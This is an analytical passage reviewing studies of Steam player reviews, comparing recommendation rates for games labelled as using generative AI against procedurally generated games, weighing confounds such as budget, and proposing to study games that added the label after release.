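In *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) analysed 508,192 English-language reviews to compare games labelled as using AI with games that use procedural generation, an older technique in which developers write rules that produce levels or landscapes. Reviewers recommended the labelled games 68.4% of the time and the procedural ones 86.3% of the time. But players often choose procedural games because they like that feature, which sets a high bar for the labelled games. The study didn't compare labelled games with ordinary unlabelled ones.

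The gap was also much smaller among paid games (78.9% against 86.9%) than among free ones (50.1% against 83.1%). The gap remained when the researchers controlled for price, playtime and whether a game was unfinished, but they didn't control for budget, the most important difference here.

Open complaints about AI explain very little of the 18-point gap in recommendation rates. Reviewers who mentioned AI recommended labelled games 49.5% of the time, but they wrote only 4.7% of the reviews. Without them, the overall rate for labelled games would rise from 68.4% to about 69.3%, closing the gap by about one point. The rest must come from players who disliked the AI without mentioning it, or who thought the games were bad.

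Jobs do come up in those complaints. "If you can't pay artists you don't deserve my support," one reviewer wrote. Others said they had enjoyed a game but voted against it to discourage studios from replacing artists. This is a real protest, though it required little sacrifice from these players because they already had the game.

Wiesinger and colleagues compared labelled games with unlabelled ones, but only 70 labelled and 19 unlabelled games had enough negative reviews for the comparison. Words associated with criticism of AI were about five percentage points more common in negative reviews of labelled games, a difference that could be due to chance. Their word list also included "lazy" and "soulless", which players might write about any bad game.

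In experiments, people have rated work lower once they knew AI made it, which suggests that the label probably loses some games a few sales. The best way to measure the loss may be to study games that added a label after release. Haro found that 22% of the labelled games with significant revenue had done so, often around the time of Valve's January 2026 rewrite. A game's budget and quality don't change when the label is added, so they can't explain a sudden drop in sales. If sales fell just after the label appeared, and sales of similar games of the same age did not, the label would be the most likely cause.
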